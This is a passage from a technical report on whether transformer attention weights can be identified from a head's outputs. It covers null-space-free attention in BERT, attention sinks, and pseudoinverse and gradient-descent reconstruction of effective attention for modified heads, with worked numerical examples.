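However, a softmax produces only non-negative weights that sum to one. In the three-token example, this rules out every alternative, because adding any nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1) changes the sum. So (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the only row with sum one that gives (0.7, 0.5). But fixing the sum adds only one equation, as if V had an extra column of ones. At least $N - d_v - 1$ free directions remain, so with a fourth token, more than one row can again give the same output.

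Suppose a fourth token has the value (0, 0), so that the four values are the corners of a square. This token attends to the four tokens with weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and its output is (0.6, 0.4). Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1) to the weights changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights. The multiple can be at most 0.2 in either direction before a weight becomes negative. Adding 0.2 times the vector gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), and subtracting it gives (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.4). Both are valid attention patterns with the output (0.6, 0.4), although the first puts no weight on the last two tokens and the second puts 80% there.

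Brunner and colleagues' general proof works the same way. Every softmax weight is strictly positive, so a small enough step in any remaining free direction keeps them all positive. The step can grow until one of the weights reaches zero.

The exception is a head that puts all its weight on one token. If the fourth token attended only to the first, its output would be the corner (1, 0), and no other average of the four corners gives that. When a head is nearly this focused, any alternative pattern must be close to the original, even in a long text, unless the chosen token's value is itself close to an average of other tokens' values. The count of free directions is therefore a poor measure of how much the alternatives can differ from a particular pattern.

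Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) restate the result for current models in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*. A layer would need about a million channels for every attention distribution over a million tokens to give a different output. They use this to argue for letting each token attend to only a small part of its context. Their experiments support the proposal more directly than the theorem does, because the theorem shows that some distinctions are lost but not that those distinctions are unimportant. When they kept only the largest attention weights, Qwen3.5-27B could skip 98% of the context with at most a small drop in performance on retrieval, mathematics and coding tasks.

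### Splitting a pattern into two parts

Brunner and colleagues proposed to deal with the ambiguity by dividing the attention matrix into a part in the left null space and a part at right angles to it:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad A^{\perp}V = AV .$$

The second part, $A^{\perp}$, is null-space-free attention. Sun and Marasović spelled out the computation. A singular value decomposition of V supplies perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span the left null space. For each row a of the attention matrix, the analyst then subtracts the part along each of them:

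$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a\cdot u_j)\,u_j .$$

In the three-token example there is one such vector, $u = (1,1,-1)/\sqrt3$. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) splits into (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which has no effect, and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), which gives the full output (0.7, 0.5). The third token had the smallest weight in the original row and has the largest in the new one. The new row sums to 0.8, and in other cases some weights turn negative. (Naim and Asher's variant keeps the sum at one.)

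Brunner and colleagues describe $A^{\perp}$ as the part of the weights that affects the output. This is true of each row as a whole, but is easy to misread when looking at single cells. Every row that differs from $a^{\perp}$ by a null-space vector gives the same output, including the row the model computed. Of these rows, $a^{\perp}$ has the smallest Euclidean norm, and it is also the solution the pseudoinverse gives.

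Suppose the third token attends only to the first, with weights (1, 0, 0). The null-space-free row is then (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). It gives nonzero weight to the second and third tokens, which the head did not use, and reduces the first token's weight from 1 to 2/3.

The effect grows with text length. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the null-space-free map leaves some fraction of that weight in the token's own cell and spreads the difference over other cells. Averaged over the tokens, this fraction is rank(V)/N, because the diagonal of the projection matrix adds up to its rank. The average is two thirds in the example and at least half in a BERT text of up to 128 tokens if the value vectors have full rank. With 128 channels and 32,000 tokens, it is at most 0.4%. Null-space-free maps of long texts therefore look diffuse even for heads that attend to a single token. They are better suited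 to short texts, or to comparisons in which every token's weight shrinks by about the same fraction.

### What changed in BERT's maps

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention maps in BERT, whose heads have 64 channels, using Wikipedia samples of up to 128 tokens. The maps were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. Beyond that, the correlation between the maps fell as the texts got longer.

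The average map changed most at the separator token (SEP), which BERT places at the end of each text segment. In the original maps, heads in the middle layers put a lot of attention on it. In the null-space-free maps, this peak disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. The separator peak may have disappeared because the separator's value vector is close to zero. If a token's value vector is exactly zero, all the weight on that token lies in the left null space, so the projection removes it. Shrinkage alone probably does not explain the change, since an average token keeps at least half of its weight at these lengths.

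Later research on attention sinks fits this explanation. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists the separator token and the classification token (CLS) at the start of the text among the sinks in BERT-type models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model had to output nothing for certain flagged tokens. The model learned to send those tokens' attention to one token whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero.

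*Contribution Weights* shows that the small but nonzero value vectors of sinks point away from those of ordinary tokens. Setting the sink's value to zero made the outputs of weakly active heads drift towards the direction that ordinary values share. A sink can therefore suppress unwanted information as well as absorb spare attention, so its weight is not entirely irrelevant.

Brunner and colleagues also examined one passage, about the children of military families. In one head, the weight on both special tokens vanished, and the weight between "make" and a distant "them" became the largest off the diagonal. They warned against reading much into a single example.

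Sun and Marasović followed up with BERT models trained for five language tasks. They used an image classifier that other researchers had trained to sort attention maps by pattern. In a vertical pattern, most tokens attend to the same few columns, usually the special tokens. In a block pattern, tokens attend broadly within their own sentence.

| Task | Vertical, original maps | Vertical, null-space-free | Block, original maps | Block, null-space-free |
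|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

Vertical patterns became much rarer in four of the five tasks. The fifth, SST-2, changed little, probably because its inputs are single sentences, most of them far shorter than 64 tokens.

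The exact percentages may be unreliable. The classifier was trained on 400 hand-labelled maps of ordinary attention, which contain no negative weights. It may therefore have sorted the more diffuse null-space-free maps into "block" because no other category fit better. The original figures for RTE and QNLI are also identical to the decimal in four of the five pattern categories, which looks like a copying error, so one of the two declines may be wrong.

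The MRPC result is also puzzling. Brunner and colleagues found that texts in the MRPC development set average 58 tokens, so many of them should have no free directions, yet vertical patterns fell by more than half. Padding could explain this. Sun and Marasović state the condition for a null space in terms of the *maximum* sequence length, which they set to 128. If they padded every text to that length, the padding tokens would have created free directions.

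In a second test, which did not depend on the classifier, Sun and Marasović measured how much of the classification token's attention goes to different kinds of token in the last layer. In the original maps, the separator was among the top two in every task except QNLI. In the null-space-free maps, it lost this position in every task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more attention. The weight on the classification token hardly changed, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had seen in their one example. The finding about the separator is therefore better supported than the broader claim about special tokens.

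### Patterns the head could have produced

Brunner's proof shows that other valid attention patterns give the same output. Bhardwaj and colleagues objected that it does not address whether any queries and keys could produce those patterns.

Taking the logarithm of a softmax row recovers its scores up to an additive constant. A head can therefore produce an alternative pattern only if, for some choice of these row constants, the N × N score matrix can be written as $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$. That matrix has rank at most $d_k$, the number of channels in the keys. An arbitrary pattern over 128 tokens needs scores of rank about 127, but a BERT head's scores have rank at most 64.

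Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 random alternatives that met all of Brunner's conditions, and all of them needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. They concluded that attention weights are "more identifiable" than Brunner's result suggests, especially when the keys are small. They proved that the weights are still not unique when they are raw scores without the softmax, and offered a conjecture for softmax weights.

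The random test is weak evidence for it. Low-rank matrices are so rare among all matrices that random sampling would miss them even if infinitely many suitable ones existed. In a standard head, where keys and values have the same number of channels, they generally do exist:

1. Change all the keys slightly. The weights shift, and so does each token's output.
2. Adjust each token's query to restore its output. The query has $d_k$ numbers to adjust and the output has $d_v$ channels to restore, so there are as many unknowns as equations. Unless the equations happen to be degenerate, a small adjustment solves them.
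3. The new scores still come from queries and keys with $d_k$ channels, so their rank is low enough.

Some changes to the keys, such as adding the same vector to every key, do not change the weights, but most do in texts of more than $d_k + 1$ tokens. The rank limit therefore rules out the great majority of alternatives but does not make the weights unique at the usual head sizes. Counting unknowns and equations for the whole text suggests that, in long texts, the weights would be unique only if the keys had fewer than about half as many channels as the values.

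Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed two remedies. One was to use smaller keys. The other was to give every head as many value channels as the model's embeddings have, 512 in their case, and to add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. The value vectors then stayed linearly independent up to about 380 tokens rather than 512, probably because long texts contain many similar words. Neither change hurt accuracy on ten text-classification datasets. On the film reviews, a standard model with 64-channel keys scored 80.3%, the version with larger values 87.7%, and a standard model with a single key channel 88.4%. When one key channel is enough, the task probably requires little from attention, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

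### What other inputs can reveal

The alternative patterns constructed above need different queries and keys, and a head with different query and key matrices would usually behave differently on other texts. Several papers from 2026 use these differences to recover a head's internals from its outputs on many inputs.

The basic method comes from *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026). In a text with one token, that token always has a weight of 1, so the output gives its value. With two tokens, the output lies on the line between two known values, and its position gives the weights.

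Removing tokens identifies a single pattern in the four-token example. Suppose the vectors of the remaining tokens do not change when others are removed, as in a first layer without position information. The fourth token, with value (0, 0), can then attend to just itself and one other token at a time. With the first token, the output is (2/3, 0), so the first token gets twice the weight of the fourth. With the second and third tokens, the outputs are (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2), so each gets the same weight as the fourth. The softmax keeps these ratios in the full text, so the weights there must be (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

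Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, recover all the weights from a single short text once they know the value matrix. They choose tokens so that none is a combination of the others with coefficients summing to one. If the value matrix has full rank, the output then determines the softmax weights uniquely. In Brunner's case, by contrast, there are too many tokens for their values to be independent.

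The problem is harder with several heads because only the sum of their outputs is visible. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different parameters can then give identical outputs on every input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, find that if we merge heads that always have the same attention weights and drop those that cancel out, the outputs on all three-token inputs still determine the remaining heads, apart from their order.

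Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, extends the single-head result to stacks of many layers. For almost all parameters, the function from inputs to outputs determines every layer's scores. This result is for a simplified model with no causal mask, residual connections or feed-forward blocks. It can also be useless in practice, because the deeper layers' scores barely affect the output when the queries and keys are close to zero. In one test, Konda assumed that everything was known except a single parameter in the second layer. Noise in the output with a standard deviation of about 0.00000016 made the typical error in estimating that parameter larger than the parameter itself.

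This is consistent with Brunner and colleagues, who asked what can be inferred about the attention pattern A from one output on one text. Researchers with access to a model's internals do not need to infer A, because the software returns it. Non-uniqueness matters to them because later layers receive only the head's output, so differences between patterns that produce the same output cannot affect those layers.

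For effective attention the difficulty is more basic, because there is no hidden original pattern to find. Where a general formula exists, as with one gate value per head, it is the natural choice. For DEX and channel gates, an analyst who wants a single map has to add a rule for choosing among the solutions, usually by taking the shortest one.

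## Least-squares reconstruction with the pseudoinverse

Kong and colleagues computed the effective attention scores in their main analyses with the closed formula for the shortest row of weights. The formula uses only V and O', so it works however the architecture changed the output. But it also changes the ranking of tokens in an unmodified head, which makes its results easy to misread.

### From squared error to a formula

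An analyst starts with the squared difference between the output that a candidate pattern X gives and the output the head really had:

$$\lVert XV - O'\rVert^2 .$$

Each row of X affects only its own token's output, so the rows separate. For a single row x with target output o', setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x\,VV^\top = o'\,V^\top .$$

If $VV^\top$ had an inverse, this would settle the matter. But $VV^\top$ is an N × N matrix with the same rank as V, so it has no inverse when the text has more tokens than the head has channels. In the three-token example,

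$$VV^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose third row is the sum of the other two. With the second channel deleted, every row (0.7 + t, t, −t) from the previous section solves the equation.

Asking for the shortest row removes this freedom. Any part of x in the left null space adds length without changing the output, so the shortest row has no such part. The rows without one are exactly those of the form $x = cV^\top$, where c has one number per channel. Substituting this into $xV = o'$ gives $c\,V^\top V = o'$. The matrix $V^\top V$ has only $d_v$ rows and columns, and it has an inverse whenever V has rank $d_v$. Therefore

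$$x = o'\,(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = o'\,V^{+}, \qquad X = O'V^{+},$$

where $V^+$ is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse of V. In the example,

$$V^\top V = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{+} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\-1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the modified output (0.7, 0) by $V^+$ gives 0.7 times the first row of $V^+$, which is (0.467, −0.233, 0.233). These weights reproduce the output, since 0.467 + 0.233 = 0.7 and −0.233 + 0.233 = 0. Their length is 0.57, compared with 0.70 for the simpler solution (0.7, 0, 0).

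"Shortest" here means the smallest sum of squares. One large weight adds more to this sum than several small ones with the same total, so the method tends to spread weight over many tokens. If the analyst minimised the sum of absolute weights instead, the answer would be (0.7, 0, 0), whose absolute weights sum to 0.7, compared with 0.93 for the least-squares answer. There is no basis in the head for choosing one rule over the other. The negative weight on the second token comes from the least-squares rule, since (0.7, 0, 0) gives the same output without it.

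### Singular values in the formula

When V has a rank below $d_v$, $V^\top V$ has no inverse either, but the singular value decomposition still gives a pseudoinverse. It writes V as a sum of simple pieces:

$$V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k r_k^\top, \qquad V^{+} = \sum_{\sigma_k>0} \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\, r_k u_k^\top .$$

Each $r_k$ is one of the directions in channel space described earlier, such as the two diagonals in the example. Each $u_k$ is a unit vector with one number per token, and using it as a row of weights moves the output along $r_k$ by $\sigma_k$. The recovered row is then

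$$x = \sum_{\sigma_k>0} \frac{o'\cdot r_k}{\sigma_k}\,u_k^\top .$$

For each direction, the analyst measures how far the output extends along it, divides by the singular value, and multiplies the matching token pattern by the result. The output (0.7, 0) extends 0.495 along both diagonals. Along the strong diagonal, dividing by 1.73 and multiplying by $(1,1,2)/\sqrt6$ gives (0.117, 0.117, 0.233). Along the weak one, dividing by 1 and multiplying by $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives (0.35, −0.35, 0). These two rows add up to the answer above.

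In *FAAST*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same algebra to adapt a pretrained model to labelled examples, solving a regression in one step instead of training. Part of their method amounts to finding the signed weights on stored keys that best reproduce a query, which they call "pseudoinverse attention". Replacing the keys with value vectors and the query with the modified output gives the effective attention discussed here.

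### The procedure for a DEX head

For a head with DEX, the procedure that Kong and colleagues describe comes to five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the head's attention weights A and value matrix V. Take the learned matrix $W_D$ and multiply it by λ.
2. Compute the output before and after the change, $O = AV$ and $O' = O(I - W_D)$.
3. Compute $V^+$ numerically.
4. Multiply to get the effective attention, $X = O'V^+ = AV(I-W_D)V^+$.
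5. Compare the result with a pattern found by gradient descent, which is the subject of the next section.

Kong and colleagues also allow an analyst to treat λ as roughly 1. That seems risky, because λ is learned and starts near zero. If its final value were 0.5, setting it to 1 would double the apparent change.

They warn that the pseudoinverse can be sensitive if V is ill-conditioned, meaning that some singular values are far smaller than the largest, or if V has a significant null space. An ill-conditioned V makes the weights numerically unstable, which has standard remedies. A large null space causes no instability, but it means that the minimum-length rule, rather than the output, determines most of the map, and more careful arithmetic does not help.

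### What the method gives for an unmodified head

If the architecture leaves the attention output unchanged, that output is (0.7, 0.5). The pseudoinverse then returns (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the row from the previous section with no null-space component, instead of the softmax weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The third token therefore gets the largest weight, although softmax gave it the smallest.

This happens in general. Putting the unmodified output O = AV into the formula gives

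$$X = AVV^{+}.$$

The matrix $VV^+$ is the projection that removes the left-null-space part of every row, so $AVV^+$ is null-space-free attention. A difference between X and the softmax map therefore mixes the architecture's change with the projection's. To isolate the architecture's part, the analyst should subtract $AVV^+$ instead:

$$X - AVV^{+} = (O'-O)V^{+}.$$

This difference is zero when the output has not changed. In the example with the deleted channel, the choice of baseline reverses two of the three signs:

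| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Null-space-free attention | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Recovered after the deletion | 0.467 | −0.233 | 0.233 |
| Change from the softmax weights | −0.033 | −0.533 | +0.033 |
| Change from the null-space-free attention | +0.167 | −0.333 | −0.167 |

Compared with the proper baseline, the deletion raises the first token's weight and lowers the third's by the same amount, though it seems to barely change either one when compared with the softmax weights. The baseline also matters when comparing heads. DEX modifies only half the heads in each layer by default, so an analyst who plots X for those heads and A for the rest will see differences that DEX did not cause.

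Sun and Marasović say that null-space-free weights can be larger than 1, which should be impossible for an unmodified softmax head. A softmax row has a length of at most 1, a projection cannot lengthen it, and no single weight can exceed the length of its row. A value above 1 in the baseline map therefore points to a numerical error. Modified heads have no such limit, since the architecture can make their output arbitrarily long.

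### Exact fits and leftover error

Applying the recovered weights to the values gives $XV = O'V^+V$. The matrix $V^+V$ projects outputs onto the span of the value vectors. If $V$ has rank $d_v$, the value vectors span the whole channel space, so $V^+V$ is the identity and the fit is exact for every $O'$. Otherwise, the error is the part of $O'$ outside that span.

The one-token text from earlier has such an error. Its token has the value (1, 1), and a gate changes the output to (1, 0). The pseudoinverse gives the best possible weight, 0.5, which produces (0.5, 0.5) and still misses the target by 0.5 in each channel.

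With 50 tokens and 128 channels, the value vectors span at most 50 dimensions, leaving at least 78 that they don't span. The unmodified output always lies in their span, so all of the reconstruction error comes from the architecture's change to the output. If that change pointed in a random direction, at least 61% of its squared length would lie outside the span.

Longer texts usually remove the problem. Krishnan and Schulz (2026), in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, found that with 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text, every head's value matrix in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B had the full rank of 128. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) measured the ranks of value matrices on random sequences from four datasets, including children's stories and Python code. The ranks were very high in the middle layers, so an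 exact fit is a fairly safe assumption there, but it is worth checking in other layers.

In a long text, the pseudoinverse would reproduce O' exactly even if O' were replaced with random numbers, so an exact fit is not evidence that the weights are right. A small value of $\lVert XV-O'\rVert$ shows little more than that the code works.

Short texts have the opposite problem. If the value vectors are independent, at most one pattern gives any particular output, and the baseline $AVV^+$ is A itself, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) confirmed for short inputs. So in short texts the analyst gets a unique answer that may not fit, and in long texts one that fits but is not unique. (For every token except the last, the formula also puts weight on later tokens, which a causal model cannot do.)

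An exact solution does not depend on how the channels are scaled or mixed, because any weights $X$ that solve $XV = O'$ also solve $XVM = O'M$ for any invertible matrix $M$. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the same whether the values are taken before or after the output projection, provided the projection loses no direction. When no exact solution exists, the two choices can give different least-squares weights.

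### Each weight depends on the token's value vector

The derivation gave the recovered row as $cV^\top$, so its individual weights are inner products:

$$x_{ij} = c_i\cdot v_j, \qquad c_i = o'_i\,(V^\top V)^{-1} .$$

The vector $c_i$ is a rescaled copy of the output. In the example it is (0.467, −0.233), and its inner products with (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are the three weights. If all the singular values equaled some σ, $c_i$ would be the output divided by σ², and each token's weight would be proportional to the inner product of its value with the output. The softmax weights, and therefore the queries and keys, affect the recovered pattern only through the output.

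Two tokens with equal value vectors therefore always get equal weights. Suppose the third token's value were (1, 0), the same as the first token's. With softmax weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the output is (0.7, 0.3), and the pseudoinverse gives (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). It splits the combined weight of the first and third tokens evenly, which loses the first token's higher weight.

Real models often produce equal value vectors. Many encode position by rotating the queries and keys but, as Krishnan and Schulz point out, not the values. If a model has no other source of position information, every occurrence of "the" in a text has the same value vector in the first layer. A head there could attend only to the nearest "the", and the recovered map would still give every "the" the same weight. In later layers the values also reflect context, so the weights differ, but tokens with similar values still tend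 to get similar weights.

The formula also gives tokens with short value vectors smaller weights than their contributions justify. Some reduction seems reasonable, since attention to such tokens is nearly a "no-op", as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) puts it. But suppose two tokens have single-channel values of 1 and 0.1 and softmax weights of 0.1 and 0.9. They contribute almost equally to the output of 0.19, with 0.1 from the first and 0.09 from the second. The pseudoinverse gives them weights of 0.188 and 0.019, which attributes 99% of the output to the first token. This happens because the pseudoinverse picks the shortest row of weights that reproduces the output, and a longer value vector moves the output further per unit of weight.

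### Tests with known answers

Gates and XSA have exact effective weights, so we can use them to test the pseudoinverse reconstruction. The table shows the reconstruction for every earlier change to the third token's output in this report, except the gated XSA of Limite 1B.

| Change to the third token's output | New output | Weights from the exact formula | Weights from the pseudoinverse |
|---|---|---|---|
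| None | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) |
| One gate of 0.5 for the whole head | (0.35, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.15, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.05, 0.2) |
| XSA | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| Second channel deleted | (0.7, 0) | no general formula | (0.467, −0.233, 0.233) |
| DEX, half of channel 1 subtracted from channel 2 | (0.7, 0.15) | no general formula | (0.417, −0.133, 0.283) |

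The method handles the gate well if the analyst compares the recovered weights with the "None" row. All three are half their values in that row, which matches what the gate did. Comparing them with the softmax weights instead would wrongly suggest that the gate left the third token's weight unchanged and cut the second token's weight to a sixth.

Least-squares reconstruction fails on XSA. The true change affects only the token's weight on itself, which falls from 0.2 to −0.4. The recovered row has zero in that cell and a negative weight on the second token, whose true weight did not change. Subtracting the baseline helps only partly. The recovered change is then (−0.2, −0.2, −0.4) instead of (0, 0, −0.6), so the largest entry is in the right place but a third too small in magnitude, and the other two entries should be zero.

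The reason is the same as for the unmodified head. If E is any pattern that reproduces the modified output exactly, then

$$X = O'V^{+} = EVV^{+},$$

so the pseudoinverse returns E without its null-space part. For XSA that part is (0.4, 0.4, −0.4), and removing it from (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0).

The zero on the diagonal arises partly because XSA makes a token's output perpendicular to its own value vector. When the singular values are nearly equal, the recovered diagonal weight is roughly proportional to the inner product of these vectors, which is zero. In a long text with such singular values, the pseudoinverse would therefore recover almost no self-attention in an XSA head, whatever the exact diagonal weight is. An analyst who did not know the exact formula would miss XSA's main effect.

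The diagonal entries of $VV^+$, which statisticians call leverages, limit how large these errors can be. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and a token has a high leverage if its value vector is unlike those of the other tokens. If a token has leverage $h_j = 1$, the reconstruction recovers its exact weight. Otherwise the error can be as large as $\sqrt{1-h_j}$ times the length of the exact row. In the XSA example, every leverage is 2/3, so the errors can be as large as 0.41, and they are all 0.4.

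The leverage is also the fraction of a one-cell change that appears in the correct cell, as with the −0.4 out of −0.6. Its average, rank(V)/N from the previous section, is 12.5% for 128 channels and 1,024 tokens. At these sizes, the recovered map would on average show an eighth of XSA's change on the diagonal and spread the rest of the visible effect over other tokens. Publishing the leverages with a recovered map would show readers which cells they can trust.

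### When some directions are weak

Small singular values lead to large weights. Consider two tokens with nearly identical values, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). If the output is (1, 0), the only weights that reproduce it are (1, 0). If a gate or projection moves the output to (1, 0.01), the only weights that reproduce it are (−9, 10). A 1% change in the output turns an ordinary pattern into two large weights that almost cancel.

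The available measurements suggest that such extremes are uncommon in long texts. Krishnan and Schulz stacked the values of all eight value heads in layer 15 of Mistral-7B and found that the largest singular value was only 2.7 times the smallest. They attribute this to the value matrix spreading information over many channels, because a head has to preserve the content of the values under many different weightings. But stacking can hide a weak direction in one head behind a strong one in another. The ratio for the stack cannot exceed the ratio for the worst single head, so that head's ratio is at least 2.7.

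*SD-Cache* (2026) measured heads separately in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 768-token documents. After removing the first token and subtracting the average value vector, 77 of the 128 directions held 90% of the variance in a typical head, compared with 103 for random numbers. The other 51 held the remaining 10%, so their singular values would be about 2.4 times smaller on average, which is harmless. The true spread is probably wider, because the pseudoinverse uses the values without subtracting their average. Zhai's finding that values within a text are positively correlated suggests that this average adds one especially strong direction.

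Text length matters more than these figures suggest. For random Gaussian values with 128 channels, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is about 2 with 1,024 tokens, 6 with 256 tokens and 18 with 160. With exactly 128 tokens it is typically several hundred. The recovered weights are therefore least stable when the text has as many tokens as channels, which would otherwise be the ideal length because the weights are both unique and exact.

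One remedy is to treat small singular values as zero. In the example with nearly identical tokens, this gives weights of about (0.5, 0.5) and leaves an error of just under 0.01. PyTorch and NumPy do this automatically, but with very different thresholds relative to the largest singular value. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.pinv* computes its threshold by multiplying the larger dimension of the matrix by the rounding unit of the number format. For 1,024 tokens in single precision, it discards singular values below about 0.0001 of the largest. NumPy uses $10^{-15}$ by default, whatever the format.

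The difference between the default thresholds matters in the first layer when a short text repeats a word. The two copies have the same value vector, so one singular value should be zero, but in single precision it may come out as a ten-millionth of the largest. PyTorch discards this value, but NumPy divides by it, so a modified output can produce weights in the millions. Neither default accounts for the model's precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4%, and converting the values to a finer format does not restore the lost digits. Kong and colleagues say only that they computed $V^+$ numerically, so a replication would have to choose its own threshold.

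Bao and colleagues use a much higher cut-off, by default 1/N of the largest singular value. They aim to predict new examples, and weak directions often contain noise that does not carry over. Effective attention describes an existing output, so it does not need to generalise, and a high cut-off can remove the effect under study. In the three-token example, discarding the weak diagonal would give (0.117, 0.117, 0.233). These weights produce the output (0.35, 0.35), in which the deleted channel is as strong as the other.

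Ridge regression is a gentler remedy. It adds a penalty α on the squared length of the weights, which changes the formula to

$$x = o'\,(V^\top V + \alpha I)^{-1}V^\top .$$

The inverse always exists for positive α. Each direction keeps a fraction $\sigma_k^2/(\sigma_k^2+\alpha)$ of its original weight, so weak directions shrink more than strong ones, contrary to Bao and colleagues' statement that ridge regression shrinks all directions uniformly. With a deliberately heavy penalty of α = 1, the strong diagonal in the example keeps 75% of its weight and the weak one keeps 50%. The recovered row becomes (0.263, −0.088, 0.175), and its output is (0.438, 0.088) instead of (0.7, 0).

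For long texts the plain pseudoinverse is probably good enough, and regularisation is mainly useful when the number of tokens is close to the number of channels. Anyone who regularises should compute the baseline from O with the same settings, because otherwise the shrinkage will look like an effect of the architecture.

### Computing cost

Sun and Marasović found null-space-free attention slow to compute because every head needs its own decomposition for every text, so they recommend using a subset of the data for quantitative work. Some of this computation is avoidable. Their procedure subtracts null-space directions one at a time, and with 32,000 tokens and 128 channels there are 31,872 of them. The formula $AVV^+$ gives the same result using only the other 128 directions. Models in which several heads share one value matrix also need fewer decompositions. Mistral-7B needs 8 per layer,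 compared with 40 for LLaMA-2-13B, whose heads don't share value matrices.

PyTorch's documentation recommends using its least-squares solver instead of computing the pseudoinverse, because the solver is faster and more numerically stable. The solver requires the unknown matrix to be the right-hand factor, so an analyst would have to transpose the problem to $V^\top X^\top = O'^\top$.

Another shortcut is to work with $V^\top V$, which has 128 rows and columns however long the text is. Bao and colleagues update the corresponding matrix for their keys by adding the contribution of each new batch. But forming $V^\top V$ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. A ratio of 3 becomes a harmless 9, but a ratio of 3,000 becomes 9 million, which leaves almost no accurate digits in single precision.

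For long texts, the map itself requires the most resources. With 32,000 tokens, X has about a billion entries and takes up roughly 4 gigabytes per head in single precision. A single row requires far less. Once the analyst has $V^+$, computing the last token's effective weights takes about 4 million multiplications.

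## Optimising the attention pattern separately for each input

Kong and colleagues checked the pseudoinverse method using gradient descent. They initialised X to the softmax weights A, then took 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 to reduce the squared error $\lVert XV-O'\rVert^2$, keeping the model's parameters fixed. V and O' differ between inputs, so each input needs its own optimisation.

With enough steps, the search finds the smallest change to the softmax weights that gives the modified output, so it edits the existing map, whereas the pseudoinverse builds a new one. A one-line formula computes the same change directly. After only 100 steps, the search can still be far from this solution, and the unfinished map looks like ordinary attention.

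### Where the search ends

For one row x with target output o', the gradient of the squared error is $2(xV-o')V^\top$. At a learning rate of 0.001, each step is therefore

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.002\,(xV-o')\,V^\top .$$

Every correction has the form $cV^\top$, and rows of that form have no part in the left null space. The search therefore never alters the null-space part of its starting point. *CNN-based regularisation for CT image reconstructions* (2022) notes the same limitation when this iteration reconstructs medical scans. The rest of the row moves until the error is as small as possible, so a search that starts at A ends at

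$$X_\infty = A + (O'-AV)\,V^{+}.$$

In the example with the deleted channel, the search converges to (0.667, −0.033, 0.033), while the pseudoinverse gives (0.467, −0.233, 0.233). Both rows produce the output (0.7, 0). They differ by (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), the null-space part of the softmax row, which the search keeps and the pseudoinverse discards.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) states that when many exact solutions exist, gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point, whatever the step size, provided it converges. This solution seems more useful for an attention map than the shortest row, because the reader usually wants to know how the architecture changed a map they already have. It also removes the baseline problem, because if the architecture doesn't change the output, the error is zero from the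 start and the search returns the softmax weights. Otherwise, $X_\infty - A$ equals $(O'-O)V^{+}$, the same corrected difference that the pseudoinverse gives only after the analyst subtracts null-space-free attention.

The table adds the search to the earlier tests on the third token.

| Change to the output | Exact formula | Search, 100 steps | Search, converged | Pseudoinverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
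| None | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) |
| One gate of 0.5 | (0.25, 0.15, 0.1) | (0.446, 0.264, 0.110) | (0.35, 0.25, 0) | (0.15, 0.05, 0.2) |
| XSA | (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) | (0.410, 0.210, 0.019) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| Second channel deleted | none | (0.508, 0.217, 0.125) | (0.667, −0.033, 0.033) | (0.467, −0.233, 0.233) |
| DEX | none | (0.505, 0.242, 0.147) | (0.617, 0.067, 0.083) | (0.417, −0.133, 0.283) |

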